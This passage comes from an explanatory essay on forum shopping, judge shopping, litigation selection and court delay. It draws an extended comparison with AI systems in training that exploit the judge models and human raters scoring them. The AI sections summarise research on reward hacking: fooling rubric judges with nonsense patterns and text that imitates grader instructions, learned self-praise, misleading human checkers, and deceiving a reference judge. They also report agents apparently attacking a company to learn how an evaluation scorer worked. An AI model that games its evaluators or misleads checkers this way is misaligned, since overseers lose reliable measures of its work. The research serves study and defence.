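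Patent owners adapted to each reform much as the model in Liu and colleagues' experiment adapted to patches. The reforms still had some effect, since patent suits in the Eastern District of Texas remain well below their 2015 peak. The law firm Finnegan notes that the companies still exposed to suits there are those with significant operations in East Texas.

### Judges who compete for cases

Klerman and Reilly argue that forum shopping is harmful mainly because it leads to "forum selling", in which judges try to attract cases. The plaintiff alone usually chooses the court, so a judge who wants more cases has to offer what plaintiffs want. Most judges don't want more patent cases, which are long and technical. But a few who do can affect the whole country, because plaintiffs can bring a large fraction of its patent cases to them.

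Ward said openly that he sought out patent cases, and he and a colleague said they found them interesting. Klerman and Reilly suggest other motives, including prestige and the money that visiting lawyers brought to local hotels and law firms. Three of the district's judges left for private practice within four years and advertised their patent experience, though Klerman and Reilly doubt that they foresaw this when they first sought the cases. Albright has since become a partner in a law firm's intellectual property team, according to Law360's *Judge Albright Joins A&O Shearman In Austin*.

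The clearest sign of favourable treatment is how rarely the Eastern District granted summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial. Accused companies make most requests for it. Between 2000 and mid-2015, the district ended 0.8 percent of its patent cases this way, compared with 3.7 percent elsewhere. Some of this gap may reflect the kind of case the district attracted, because many plaintiffs there made no products and sued to collect quick settlements. But its judges also granted a smaller share of requests, 26 percent compared with 45 percent in the Northern District of California. They also required patent litigants, but not other litigants, to get permission before making a request.

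Accused companies that sued first rarely chose the district. It received 15.1 percent of all patent cases but only 2.5 percent of those in which an accused company sued first. In 2012 and 2013, accused companies brought 37 such suits against patent owners based entirely in the district, and filed two of them there. Defenders of the court say that it attracted cases by being fast, expert and predictable, but those qualities should have attracted accused companies too.

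This is good evidence that the court favoured patent owners, but it doesn't show that the judges were responsible. Patent owners won 72 percent of jury trials there, compared with 61 percent nationally, so an accused company might have stayed away because of the jurors. Klerman and Reilly reply that the judges and jurors have a combined effect, since a judge who denies summary judgment sends more cases to those jurors.

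Judges who try to attract cases don't always succeed. The Western District of Pennsylvania adopted special patent rules in 2005 and saw almost no increase in patent cases. Judges can also discourage cases. Two judges in Delaware changed their procedures in 2014, mostly in ways that helped accused companies, and the district's share of patent cases fell from 22 percent in 2013 to 8 percent in the first half of 2015.

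Klerman and Reilly conclude that standards give judges more room than rules do to favour plaintiffs. Judges need some freedom to condemn schemes that nobody foresaw, but they can use the same freedom to attract cases to their courts.

### Suits against the government

Choosing a judge matters most when one judge can block a policy across the country. The Southeast Texas Record reports that Texas filed dozens of suits against the Biden administration, several of them in Amarillo, where Matthew Kacsmaryk was the only judge.

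The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, responded in March 2024. U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) announced that courts would randomly assign a judge from the whole district to any civil suit seeking to block or compel state or federal action. The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* (2024) is weaker. It applies the policy to suits with statewide or nationwide effect, says only that courts "should" follow it, and leaves them discretion over assignments. To close one way around the policy, it advises a judge to return a case for random reassignment if the plaintiff chose that judge by filing a narrower suit and then asks for a nationwide order within 30 days.

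The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, declined to change how it assigns cases. Its chief judge, Godbey (2024), told the Senate majority leader that federal law gives courts wide latitude over assignments. He added that jury trials would have to take place in the division where the plaintiff filed, so judges from elsewhere would have to travel. That is a real burden in ordinary cases, but judges generally decide whether to block a government policy without a jury. ABA Journal reports that the appeals judge James Ho also objected, calling the random-assignment policy a product of political pressure. Mead, in *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law*, finds the resistance surprising because every federal court already treats random assignment as the normal rule.

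Daniel and Alex Klerman studied challenges to the Biden and Trump administrations' immigration policies. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026), they found that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both chose favourable courts, but only conservatives chose particular judges. The limited evidence so far suggested that the Conference's policy had not worked, and neither had *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted orders that protect people outside a lawsuit.

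Even if every district fully followed the Conference's policy, plaintiffs could still file in a district where most judges are likely to agree with them. The Klermans therefore recommend drawing judges from the whole country for cases of national importance. Congress has considered narrower changes, but *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* (Bublé, 2026) reports that court observers expect little from a Republican senator's bill.

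### Dropping a case before the ruling

Random assignment works only if plaintiffs have to accept the judge they draw. Fackrell (2026), in *Judge Shopping & Schedule A (Guest Blog Post)*, describes how some plaintiffs in the federal court in Chicago avoid this. They sue a group of defendants together. If they draw a judge they dislike, they drop all but one defendant and file a new case against the others, which goes to another randomly chosen judge. Some repeat this until they get a judge they want. If a quarter of the judges are acceptable and each draw is independent, the chance of getting one within five draws is

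1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76.

Some of these plaintiffs say they are complying with judges' different views on how many defendants one case may include. Fackrell replies that, whatever they intend, most of their claims end up before more accommodating judges. Some judges have imposed sanctions. Under federal procedure, a plaintiff who voluntarily dismisses the same claim a second time generally cannot bring it again.

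A defendant can sometimes end a case by giving the plaintiff what she asked for. Federal courts decide only live disputes, and a case is moot if a ruling would no longer make a practical difference to the parties. New York City used to restrict where gun owners could take their handguns. After the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge, the city relaxed the rule and the state changed its law. In 2020 the Court held that the plaintiffs' original claim was moot. The gun owners could travel with their handguns, but the city had avoided a precedent. To discourage this tactic, courts require a defendant who voluntarily stops the disputed conduct to show that the conduct is not reasonably likely to resume.

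Litigants can also shape precedent by settling. In the early 2010s, civil rights groups feared that the Supreme Court would limit the Fair Housing Act to intentional discrimination. St Paul, Minnesota, withdrew an appeal on the question in 2012 after talks with the Justice Department, and the parties in a New Jersey case on the same question settled in 2013, weeks before argument. In 2015, the Court ruled 5–4 that the act also covers policies with discriminatory effects. The same nine justices had sat since 2010, so the delay may not have affected the outcome, unless the facts of the later case helped.

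A party that has already lost has less room to shape precedent by settling. In *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994), the Supreme Court held that settling during an appeal does not normally entitle the loser to have the lower court's decision vacated.

### Which disputes produce precedents

In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why cases that reach judgment are unusual. Suppose a plaintiff puts her chance of winning at Pₚ, the defendant puts it at P_d, the judgment would be worth J, and going to trial would cost the two sides C in total. If settling costs nothing, they go to trial only when

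Pₚ − P_d > C ÷ J.

If a claim is worth 100 and a trial would cost each side 10, the two sides settle unless the plaintiff rates its chance of winning more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant does. Disagreements that large are most likely in close cases, so clear cases rarely go to trial. Priest and Klein predicted that if both sides have the same amount at stake and estimate their chances accurately enough, plaintiffs will win about half of the cases that go to trial, whether or not the law favours them.

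The prediction makes win rates hard to interpret. If everyone knows that East Texas jurors favour patent owners, companies will settle on terms that reflect this, and the remaining trials may look much like trials elsewhere. The reported win rates of 72 and 61 percent could therefore understate the difference between the juries. But Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee showed in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that, even when settlement affects which cases reach trial, plaintiffs still win more often under plausible assumptions when the law favours them.

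The two sides often have different amounts at stake. Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) distinguished "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players" such as insurers and government agencies. A repeat player can give up money in one case to get a better rule for the next, while a one-shotter usually cares only about her own result.

Suppose two customers sue an insurer over the same clause in its policies. Each claims 100, thinks she has an 80 percent chance of winning, and would spend 10 on a trial, so each will accept any settlement above 70. A trial would also cost the insurer 10, and a defeat would oblige it to pay another 1,000 on later claims. The insurer estimates its chance of losing to the first customer at 50 percent. It would pay up to

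0.5 × (100 + 1,000) + 10 = 560

to keep her case out of court. The second customer has poor facts, and the insurer has only a 5 percent chance of losing to her. It would pay her at most

0.05 × (100 + 1,000) + 10 = 65,

which she refuses. The court hears only the second case and probably rules for the insurer. Later judges and lawyers then find a precedent in the insurer's favour and no sign of the stronger claim. A program trained on published rulings would also learn from this record.

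A repeat player that benefits from a bad rule can pay its strongest challengers to settle, one by one. This weakens the theory that litigation gradually removes bad rules because the people they hurt keep suing.

Groups that want to change the law can select cases too. Before *Brown v. Board of Education*, the NAACP's lawyers challenged segregation in graduate and law schools, where states found it especially hard to claim that they offered black students equal facilities. Those victories gave them precedents to use against segregation in ordinary schools. They used the same technique as the insurer, which suggests that selecting cases isn't an abuse in itself. The problem is that the court sees only the cases that one side chose to bring and the other chose not to settle.

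The parties also influence which facts a court considers. Under the economic loss rule, a lawyer has reason to emphasise a homeowner's ruined furniture as well as the leaking windows. Liberty Global admitted that parts of its tax plan lacked economic substance, which left the courts to concentrate on whether the economic substance doctrine applied at all, and the company lost on that question.

### The case for letting litigants choose

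The law often deliberately gives plaintiffs a choice of courts. In *Ferens v. John Deere* (1990), a Pennsylvania man had lost his hand in a harvester and missed his home state's deadline for suing in tort. He sued in Mississippi, which allowed more time, and then asked to move the case to Pennsylvania. The Supreme Court ruled that the longer Mississippi deadline still applied after the move. Like Gitlitz with the tax code, he benefited from using the rules exactly as written.

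Letting litigants choose a court can also send cases to judges who understand them. When two companies name a court in a contract before any dispute arises, neither wants one that favours the other. Klerman and Reilly accept that competition for such agreements can improve courts, and cite New York, which created a commercial division with expert judges.

Competition among courts for plaintiffs could also be useful if most courts were too friendly to defendants. Klerman and Reilly answer that most commentators thought patent protection was already too strong. That may be right, but it is a view about patent policy, and the harm a court does by favouring patent owners depends partly on how much protection patents ought to have.

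### What the safeguards cost

Random assignment prevents plaintiffs from choosing a judge within a district, but it sends some cases to judges with less expertise. Lex Machina's *Is this the end for Judge Alan Albright’s dominance* (2022) lists the patent caseloads of the 12 Western District judges at the time of the order. Albright had handled 2,524 cases, and seven of the others had handled fewer than 20 each. One of the seven, Alia Moses, received her first two patent cases that week, after nearly 20 years as a judge. A nationwide draw would also prevent plaintiffs from choosing a district, but lawyers and witnesses might have to travel across the country, and a judge might know little about the place where the dispute arose.

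Limits on venue reduce plaintiffs' choice of district. After *TC Heartland*, a patent owner with claims against companies in several states may have to sue them separately, and different courts may interpret the same patent differently. The limits also let defendants influence where plaintiffs can sue. Apple closed its two stores in the Eastern District of Texas in 2019, and many observers thought it wanted to avoid patent suits there.

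Appeals can correct a judge's reading of the law, but they add expense and delay. They are less effective against forum selling. Klerman and Reilly explain that appeals courts defer to trial judges on most procedural questions and usually wait until a case is over, by which time most parties have settled. Appeals courts may also review decisions less carefully when they are busy. *Forum Crowding* describes research by Bert Huang, who found that appeals judges affirmed more lower-court decisions when their workload increased.

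Panels of three judges reduce the influence of one unusual judge. Suppose a plaintiff files before a judge who always supports him, and the court adds two colleagues who each oppose him 70 percent of the time. If the colleagues vote independently, he goes from certain victory to a 49 percent chance of defeat. But panels can strengthen the lean of a whole court. If the company in the earlier example can choose a district where every judge has a 0.3 chance of voting against it, the chance that at least two of three do so is

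3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22,

and its expected payoff rises from 55 to about 68.

Panels also take up three judges' time. From 1937 to 1976, Congress required three-judge trial courts for requests for an order blocking a federal statute as unconstitutional. It then abolished most of them, largely because they burdened judges and the Supreme Court, which had to hear the appeals directly.

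## How AI systems in training exploit the models that judge them

Unlike patent owners in Texas, an AI system in training can't choose its judge, but it may submit tens of thousands of answers to the same one. Developers use a language model as the judge when a fixed test can't grade the answers. A program can check whether a sum comes to 42, but nobody can list every good reply to a patient who asks about chest pain. A judge model can assess a reply that no one foresaw by considering the purpose of the question, much as Hand considered the purpose of the law when he interpreted the word "reorganization".

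Many of these judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual loop. The model in training writes an answer, and the judge model decides whether each criterion applies to it. The software combines those decisions into a score, which serves as the reward:

score = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) ÷ all weights.

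Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for warning about side effects and 2 for not recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that omits only the warning scores 0.7 out of 1. If the judge mistakes a vague remark for a warning, the answer scores 1, and training makes vague remarks more common.

### Judges that give credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical and science questions using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, three frontier models checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and a credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it. Under the weak judge, the share of wrong new credits rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28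 percent in science.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They marked a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only some of its parts, read claims into the answer that it never made, or accepted a remark that was merely on the right topic.

A better judge doesn't fix a bad rubric. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic scoring, reports that even when a model was trained with a strong judge, judges that compared answers without a rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This resembles *Gitlitz*, where the Supreme Court followed the text of a statute even though it allowed a windfall.

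### Predicting which flaw a model will find

A judge model may have many flaws that a model in training never discovers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which flaw a model would exploit first. Their judge models compared answers to maths problems with the correct answers, and some accepted nonsense. One accepted a lone opening brace on 63 percent of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61 percent.

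Training can reinforce such a pattern only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculated

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

In a training run with 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4 percent of answers and fools the judge 60 percent of the time is rewarded about six times per step. One that appears in 0.3 percent of answers and fools the judge 90 percent of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. The second exposes the worse flaw in the judge, but the model in training will probably exploit the first because it is rewarded more often.

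The researchers measured how often each judge accepted 14 patterns. The model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced these patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing about a quarter of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three versions of the model. Before reinforcement learning began, they measured how often each version produced each pattern and recorded their predictions.

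The main test used four judges: R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which earlier research had found exploitable; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that verifier was developed from; Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct; and xVerify-0.5B-I, which the patterns almost never fooled. Three others (General-Verifier, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) were used to test whether the method worked on new judges.

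The model exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. Planted nonsense made up a quarter of the examples in those runs, which is a large share, so the researchers added six runs with only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted the model would exploit one pattern and one of the simpler predictors predicted it would exploit the other. The last column below gives the chance that a predictor ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, for the four main judges.

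| Predictor | First exploit right, 12 main runs | First exploit right, six two-pattern runs | Chance of correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 0.97 |
| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 6 | 2 | 0.94 |
| How often the model produces it | 2 | 4 | 0.85 |

With the three new judges, the model found an exploit in five of nine runs, and exposure identified the first exploit in all five. With the four main judges, the model had exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step. That threshold correctly predicted whether the model would find an exploit in eight of the nine new runs.

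A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the model in training would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier graded 97.9 percent of ordinary answers correctly, but on hard problems the model in training exploited it in all three runs. DeepSeek's model graded only 93.3 percent correctly, but the model in training exploited it in just one run on hard problems.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In GRPO's groups, here of eight answers, if the judge accepts a share q of them, an accepted answer has the advantage

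√(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q).

This is about 1.9 when q is 0.2, a typical value for the hard problems, but only 0.7 when q is 0.64, as on the easy ones. A successful trick therefore changes the model more when honest answers rarely earn a reward.

The predictions were accurate under conditions that the researchers had arranged. Without planted patterns, the model found no exploit in 300 steps. The experiments covered one small model, maths problems with whole-number answers and 14 known patterns, and a larger model might invent others. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the model later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

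The training schedule affects when hacking takes over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this with programming tests instead of judge models. It found that a model that hacked more before training didn't necessarily reach the point where half its answers were hacks any sooner. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a small model predicted the typical time to that point for a larger one with an average error of 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for an estimate from five actual runs of each schedule. The simulator also helped the researchers find an order of training problems that nearly doubled the time before hacking took over.

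### Biases planted in a judge

Lyu and colleagues planted habits in the model and left the judges alone. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did the reverse in a test bed called CHERRL. They trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, with the reward

training score = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus was 1 if a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. Hacking showed up as a growing gap between the training score and the ordinary judge's score.

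The table compares when hacking started with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking occurred. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

| Task | Feature earning the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
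| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | Blessings | Not given | Never |
| Health advice | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health advice | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health advice | Fixed format | Not given | Never |

Within each task, the model found a bias sooner when the favored feature was more closely associated with good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training initially reinforces such a feature along with the good work it accompanies. Six hacked runs are limited evidence, but the explanation is plausible. It also fits the example of the small shop inside an otherwise empty company, since real businesses often have premises.

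The exploits lowered the quality of the answers. On a benchmark of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that read the training logs without seeing the planted bias or the ordinary judge's separate scores. It detected hacking in all six hacked runs, and its estimate of when the hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Two monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the runs. The comparison used only hacked runs, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

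### Persuasion without correctness

AI systems can exploit human judges too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards meant to imitate human approval and then had people check the answers. The checkers had three minutes to check an answer about a long story and ten minutes to check a computer program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved, before and after training (percent) |
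|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Story questions, ratings for this task | +6.0 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points in the first row. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people tried.

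Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward models for the story questions never received the stories. The software had also cut the stories so short that the model in training couldn't have worked out about 86 to 88 percent of the answers. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent and the hacking disappeared.

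Chandna and colleagues blame the missing text, but when they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, the hacking did not return, even though accuracy stayed near chance. The newer model or another change must therefore explain part of the difference. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only how strongly ordinary training produces the effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another experiment. After training on human feedback, the share of answers with top ratings rose by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common.

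### What courts have that judge models lack

In each of Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the model tried 76,800 answers on one judge, whereas Gregory got one final ruling on her plan, more than five years after she carried it out. Planners can learn from other people's cases, but those are slow and somebody has to pay for them. A human judge who saw the same trick a thousand times would also become suspicious, while a judge model normally scores each answer without any memory of the others. An AI system may also investigate how the scoring works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked.

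A court also hears from an opponent with a reason to expose weak arguments. Researchers have tried to reproduce this through debate, in which two parties defend different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading one argument for each side did not help people answer hard questions about stories. Later studies with longer exchanges had better results. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues reported that people who hadn't read the story chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate between two people, and 74 percent after hearing one adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models raised people's accuracy from 60 to 88 percent and judge models' accuracy from 48 to 76 percent.

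In 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters against the judge, which those tests didn't do. The judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points when they trained models to win debates, but it didn't improve when they trained a lone adviser to persuade. This is encouraging, because the same pressure to win helped the judge once there was an opponent. But in all these experiments the debaters could quote a story that contained the answer, and most advice and creative writing tasks have no such source.

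Some judge models, like courts, reason in writing before they decide, but the model in training usually receives only the score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained judges with and without written reasoning to imitate a stronger reference judge. On a fixed test, a large judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge slightly more than a small judge that reasoned (87.8 and 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But models trained with the non-reasoning judges exploited them and received low scores from the reference judge, while models trained with the reasoning judges received high ones.

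One of those successful models had learned to deceive the reference judge too. It avoided the task and got the judge to rate its answer highly. Revising the judge's instructions to target this trick did not stop it. The same model won about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, which was not used in its training.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, an appeal to the three frontier models would have reversed many of the weak judge's decisions to award credit, but it would have required three more judgments on every criterion. An appeal can't correct a mistake if the same tricks also work on the higher judge, and it has to come before the weight update.

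Panels depend on their members having different weaknesses. Three of Lyu and colleagues' judges accepted the lone brace on 13, 63 and 85 percent of problems. If all three had to agree, the panel would accept it on at most 13 percent, and on about

0.13 × 0.63 × 0.85 ≈ 7 percent

if their errors were independent. Such a panel would also reject more good answers. If each judge wrongly rejected 5 percent of them independently, the panel would reject about 14 percent. Lyu and colleagues didn't test panels, but Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues tested groups of reward models in 2024. The groups reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because sometimes all the members made the same error.

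Judge models lack a court's independence in that the developer who trains a model also chooses its judge, often from the same family of models. But exploitation doesn't seem to require shared origins, since the model that deceived the reference judge came from Meta's Llama family and its training judge came from Alibaba's Qwen family. It may matter more that the judge is exposed to the text it evaluates. Several of the patterns that fooled Lyu and colleagues' judges imitated instructions to the grader, whereas a litigant can flatter a judge in a brief but can't pass the brief off as the court's own rules.

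### Correcting the judge during training

Courts can revise a doctrine after seeing how people exploit it, and developers can similarly revise the criteria an AI judge uses. In 2025, MohammadHossein Rezaei and colleagues added criteria to rubrics during training by comparing the current model's answers with those of a reference model. The trained models did up to 8 percent better on benchmarks than models trained with fixed rubrics. This is evidence that the answers improved, but it doesn't directly measure how often the models exploited the judge.

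Lyu and colleagues tested a simpler correction by repeating four of their runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The model had never relied on that pattern, so it again exploited the one it had used before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the model had exploited. The model switched to another, which delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure predicted three of the four first exploits, while the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted none.

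Correcting one known flaw at a time therefore seems mainly to shift exploitation to other flaws, as happened when developers retrained a reward model on the exploits found in a clinical task. Broader corrections can reduce exploitation: Wolf and colleagues found less overoptimisation when they repeatedly retrained the reward model on fresh ratings. But the largest reductions in the judge-model experiments came from judges that never changed. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly gave credit far less often than GPT-4o-mini from the start, and no model exploited xVerify at all. Those judges did better because they had fewer flaws that the model could exploit. The experiments give much weaker support to the idea that the ability to adapt is enough to make a judge hard to exploit.

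## What can be gained before a court rules

A judge model can score an answer in seconds, but a court may take years to rule on a scheme, and the person using it can profit in the meantime. During this adjudication lag, somebody has to notice the conduct and file a case, a trial court and often an appeals court have to decide it, and the ruling then has to reach other people who did much the same thing.

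### How long each stage takes

Court statistics start on the day someone files a case, so they don't show how long the conduct went unnoticed. According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026), the median civil case in the federal district courts ended 6.9 months after filing in the year to 30 June 2026. Most of those cases ended without a trial. For civil cases that went to trial, the median time from filing to trial was 33.7 months, and 26.2 percent of pending civil cases were more than three years old.

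The median for trials is the steadier of the two, staying between 33.7 and 35.7 months since 2022, while the median for all civil cases was 22.5 months a year earlier. Courts had probably closed a large batch of old cases at once, because the number of cases over three years old fell by more than half that year.

An appeal added a median of 9.9 months, counted from the notice of appeal, in the year to 31 March 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026). U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* (2026) reports medians from 5.8 months in the Eighth Circuit to 15.9 in the Second. A case with both a trial and an appeal might therefore take about three and a half years, although medians for different groups of cases can't strictly be added together.

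In England and Wales, the median time from claim to trial between April and June 2026 was 55.9 weeks for larger civil claims and 41 weeks for small claims (Law Gazette, 2026). Both are much shorter than the American figure, but they cover county courts, which handle many routine disputes over money.

Liberty Global carried out its tax plan in December 2018 and defended it up to the Tenth Circuit, which decided *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* in 2026. The time from the plan to that decision was much longer than the medians.

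| Stage | Median in US federal courts | Liberty Global |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No official figure | The Treasury issued a regulation against such plans in 2019 |
| Filing | No official figure | The company sued for a refund in late 2020 |
| Trial court | 33.7 months to a trial | Ruling in October 2023, without a trial |
| Appeal | 9.9 months | Ruling on 21 April 2026, about 30 months later |
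| Spread | No official figure | The ruling binds federal trial courts in six states |

The appeals court refused to rehear the case on 17 August 2026, and Liberty Global then had 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to review it. Evelyn Gregory's case took a little over six years.

A ruling can also spread slowly because federal appeals courts don't bind one another. *The U.S. Court of Appeals*, a Congressional Research Service report, lists 97 disagreements among these courts that arose or deepened in 2025 and were unresolved when it was written.

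### The profit from waiting

Suppose a company gains 100 from a scheme, invests the money at 10 percent a year and loses in court five years later. It then has 100 × 1.1⁵, or about 161. If the court orders disgorgement with 4 percent interest, the company pays 100 × 1.04⁵, or about 122. It keeps about 39, even if everyone knew from the start that it would lose.

More generally, if g is the gain, r the company's yearly return, i the interest rate that the court charges and T the delay in years, a company that is certain to lose keeps

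g × [(1 + r)ᵀ − (1 + i)ᵀ].

At the same rates, it would keep about 13 after two years and about 111 after ten, which is more than the scheme itself earned.

A penalty can remove this profit. In the five-year example, a penalty of 20 percent of the gain would leave the company with about 19, and one of 40 percent would leave it with nothing. Charging interest at a rate at least as high as the company's return would also remove the profit, however long the delay. American tax law charges the federal short-term rate plus three percentage points, or plus five on large underpayments by corporations, so a company that earns more than that on its investments can still profit from waiting.

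Who holds the money during the dispute also matters. Liberty Global had paid the disputed tax first, so it could not invest that money. But a taxpayer who pays first and turns out to be right has to do without his money for years. Some gains from delay can't be repaid with interest. A company may use the time to drive a competitor out of business, for example, and a later judgment won't bring the competitor back.

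### Twenty-four versions of one scheme

Delay does more damage when people can redesign a scheme while the case is pending. If a ruling takes 24 months and a company launches a new version every month, 24 versions will precede the first ruling. If every version needs its own case and each case takes as long, about 24 versions will always be awaiting a decision:

versions awaiting a ruling = adjudication lag ÷ time between redesigns.

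A company that redesigned the scheme every week would have about 104.

One ruling can reach all the versions of a scheme if it rejects something they share. Courts generally apply their reading of a statute to earlier conduct, so launching a version before the ruling doesn't by itself protect it. The Liberty Global decision could reach this widely. Proskauer's *In Liberty Global the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* (2026) explains that the decision's test applies to any mechanical use of the tax code for an unintended benefit. McElroy, Forst and colleagues, in *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine*, expect it may encourage the tax authority to challenge a wide range of tax planning.

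Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms district court economic substance doctrine* (2026) is more doubtful because it finds little guidance in the decision on how to apply the doctrine. A planner could argue that his scheme differs in a way that matters, particularly since Liberty Global conceded so much. If a court instead bases its ruling on one detail of a scheme, such as a company that lasted only six days, the next planner can change that detail.

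Even a broad ruling can come too late to collect tax from others who used a similar plan. The American tax authority normally has three years after a taxpayer files a return to claim more tax. If another company had used a similar plan in 2018, and the authority had neither challenged it nor agreed with the company to extend the deadline, the three years would usually have ended long before April 2026.

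Since 2014, Britain's tax authority has been able to extend court rulings to similar tax schemes more quickly. After winning a case, it can send a "follower notice" to other people whose schemes the ruling covers, telling them to give up the tax advantage or risk a further penalty. In *Haworth* (2021), the UK Supreme Court cancelled one of these notices, holding that the authority must conclude that the earlier ruling would defeat the taxpayer's scheme, not just that it probably would. The procedure therefore works best for close copies, since a planner who changes the scheme enough to make the outcome debatable can still insist on a hearing.

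### Why AI might widen the gap

Even without AI, companies can redesign products faster than governments respond. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data transfer between chips. Within weeks the chipmaker Nvidia was offering the A800, whose data transfer was slow enough to comply. The government took about a year to restrict the A800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, and the government did not require a licence to export it until April 2025. The new rules did not affect the chips Nvidia had already sold.

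AI could open this kind of redesign to many more people by making it cheaper. Much of the law is hard to avoid mainly because good legal advice is expensive. If a model can supply that advice, people who can't afford a tax lawyer can also look for gaps in the law, and they can use the ones that large companies have already found. Courts could struggle even where the law uses broad standards, because thousands of people may each try a plausible variation and keep using it while they wait for a hearing.

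Private actors can also adopt new tools without the procedures that slow public agencies, and they can plan in private while governments publish their rules. They may need only one usable gap in those rules. A company whose regulated product is an AI system can use it to produce legal arguments in its own defence.

Governments have advantages of their own:

- They set the terms on which people can bring disputes, and could create specialised bodies for particular fields.
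- They can require a licence before an activity starts, or restrict where it happens and monitor it, which leaves less room for redesign.
- Some have far more money than most of the people they regulate, and could secure early access to the strongest models.
- They choose when a rule takes effect, so they can spend months searching a draft for loopholes before anyone else sees it.
- They could use AI to predict how judges will apply a broad standard, or to write rules that cover many more situations.

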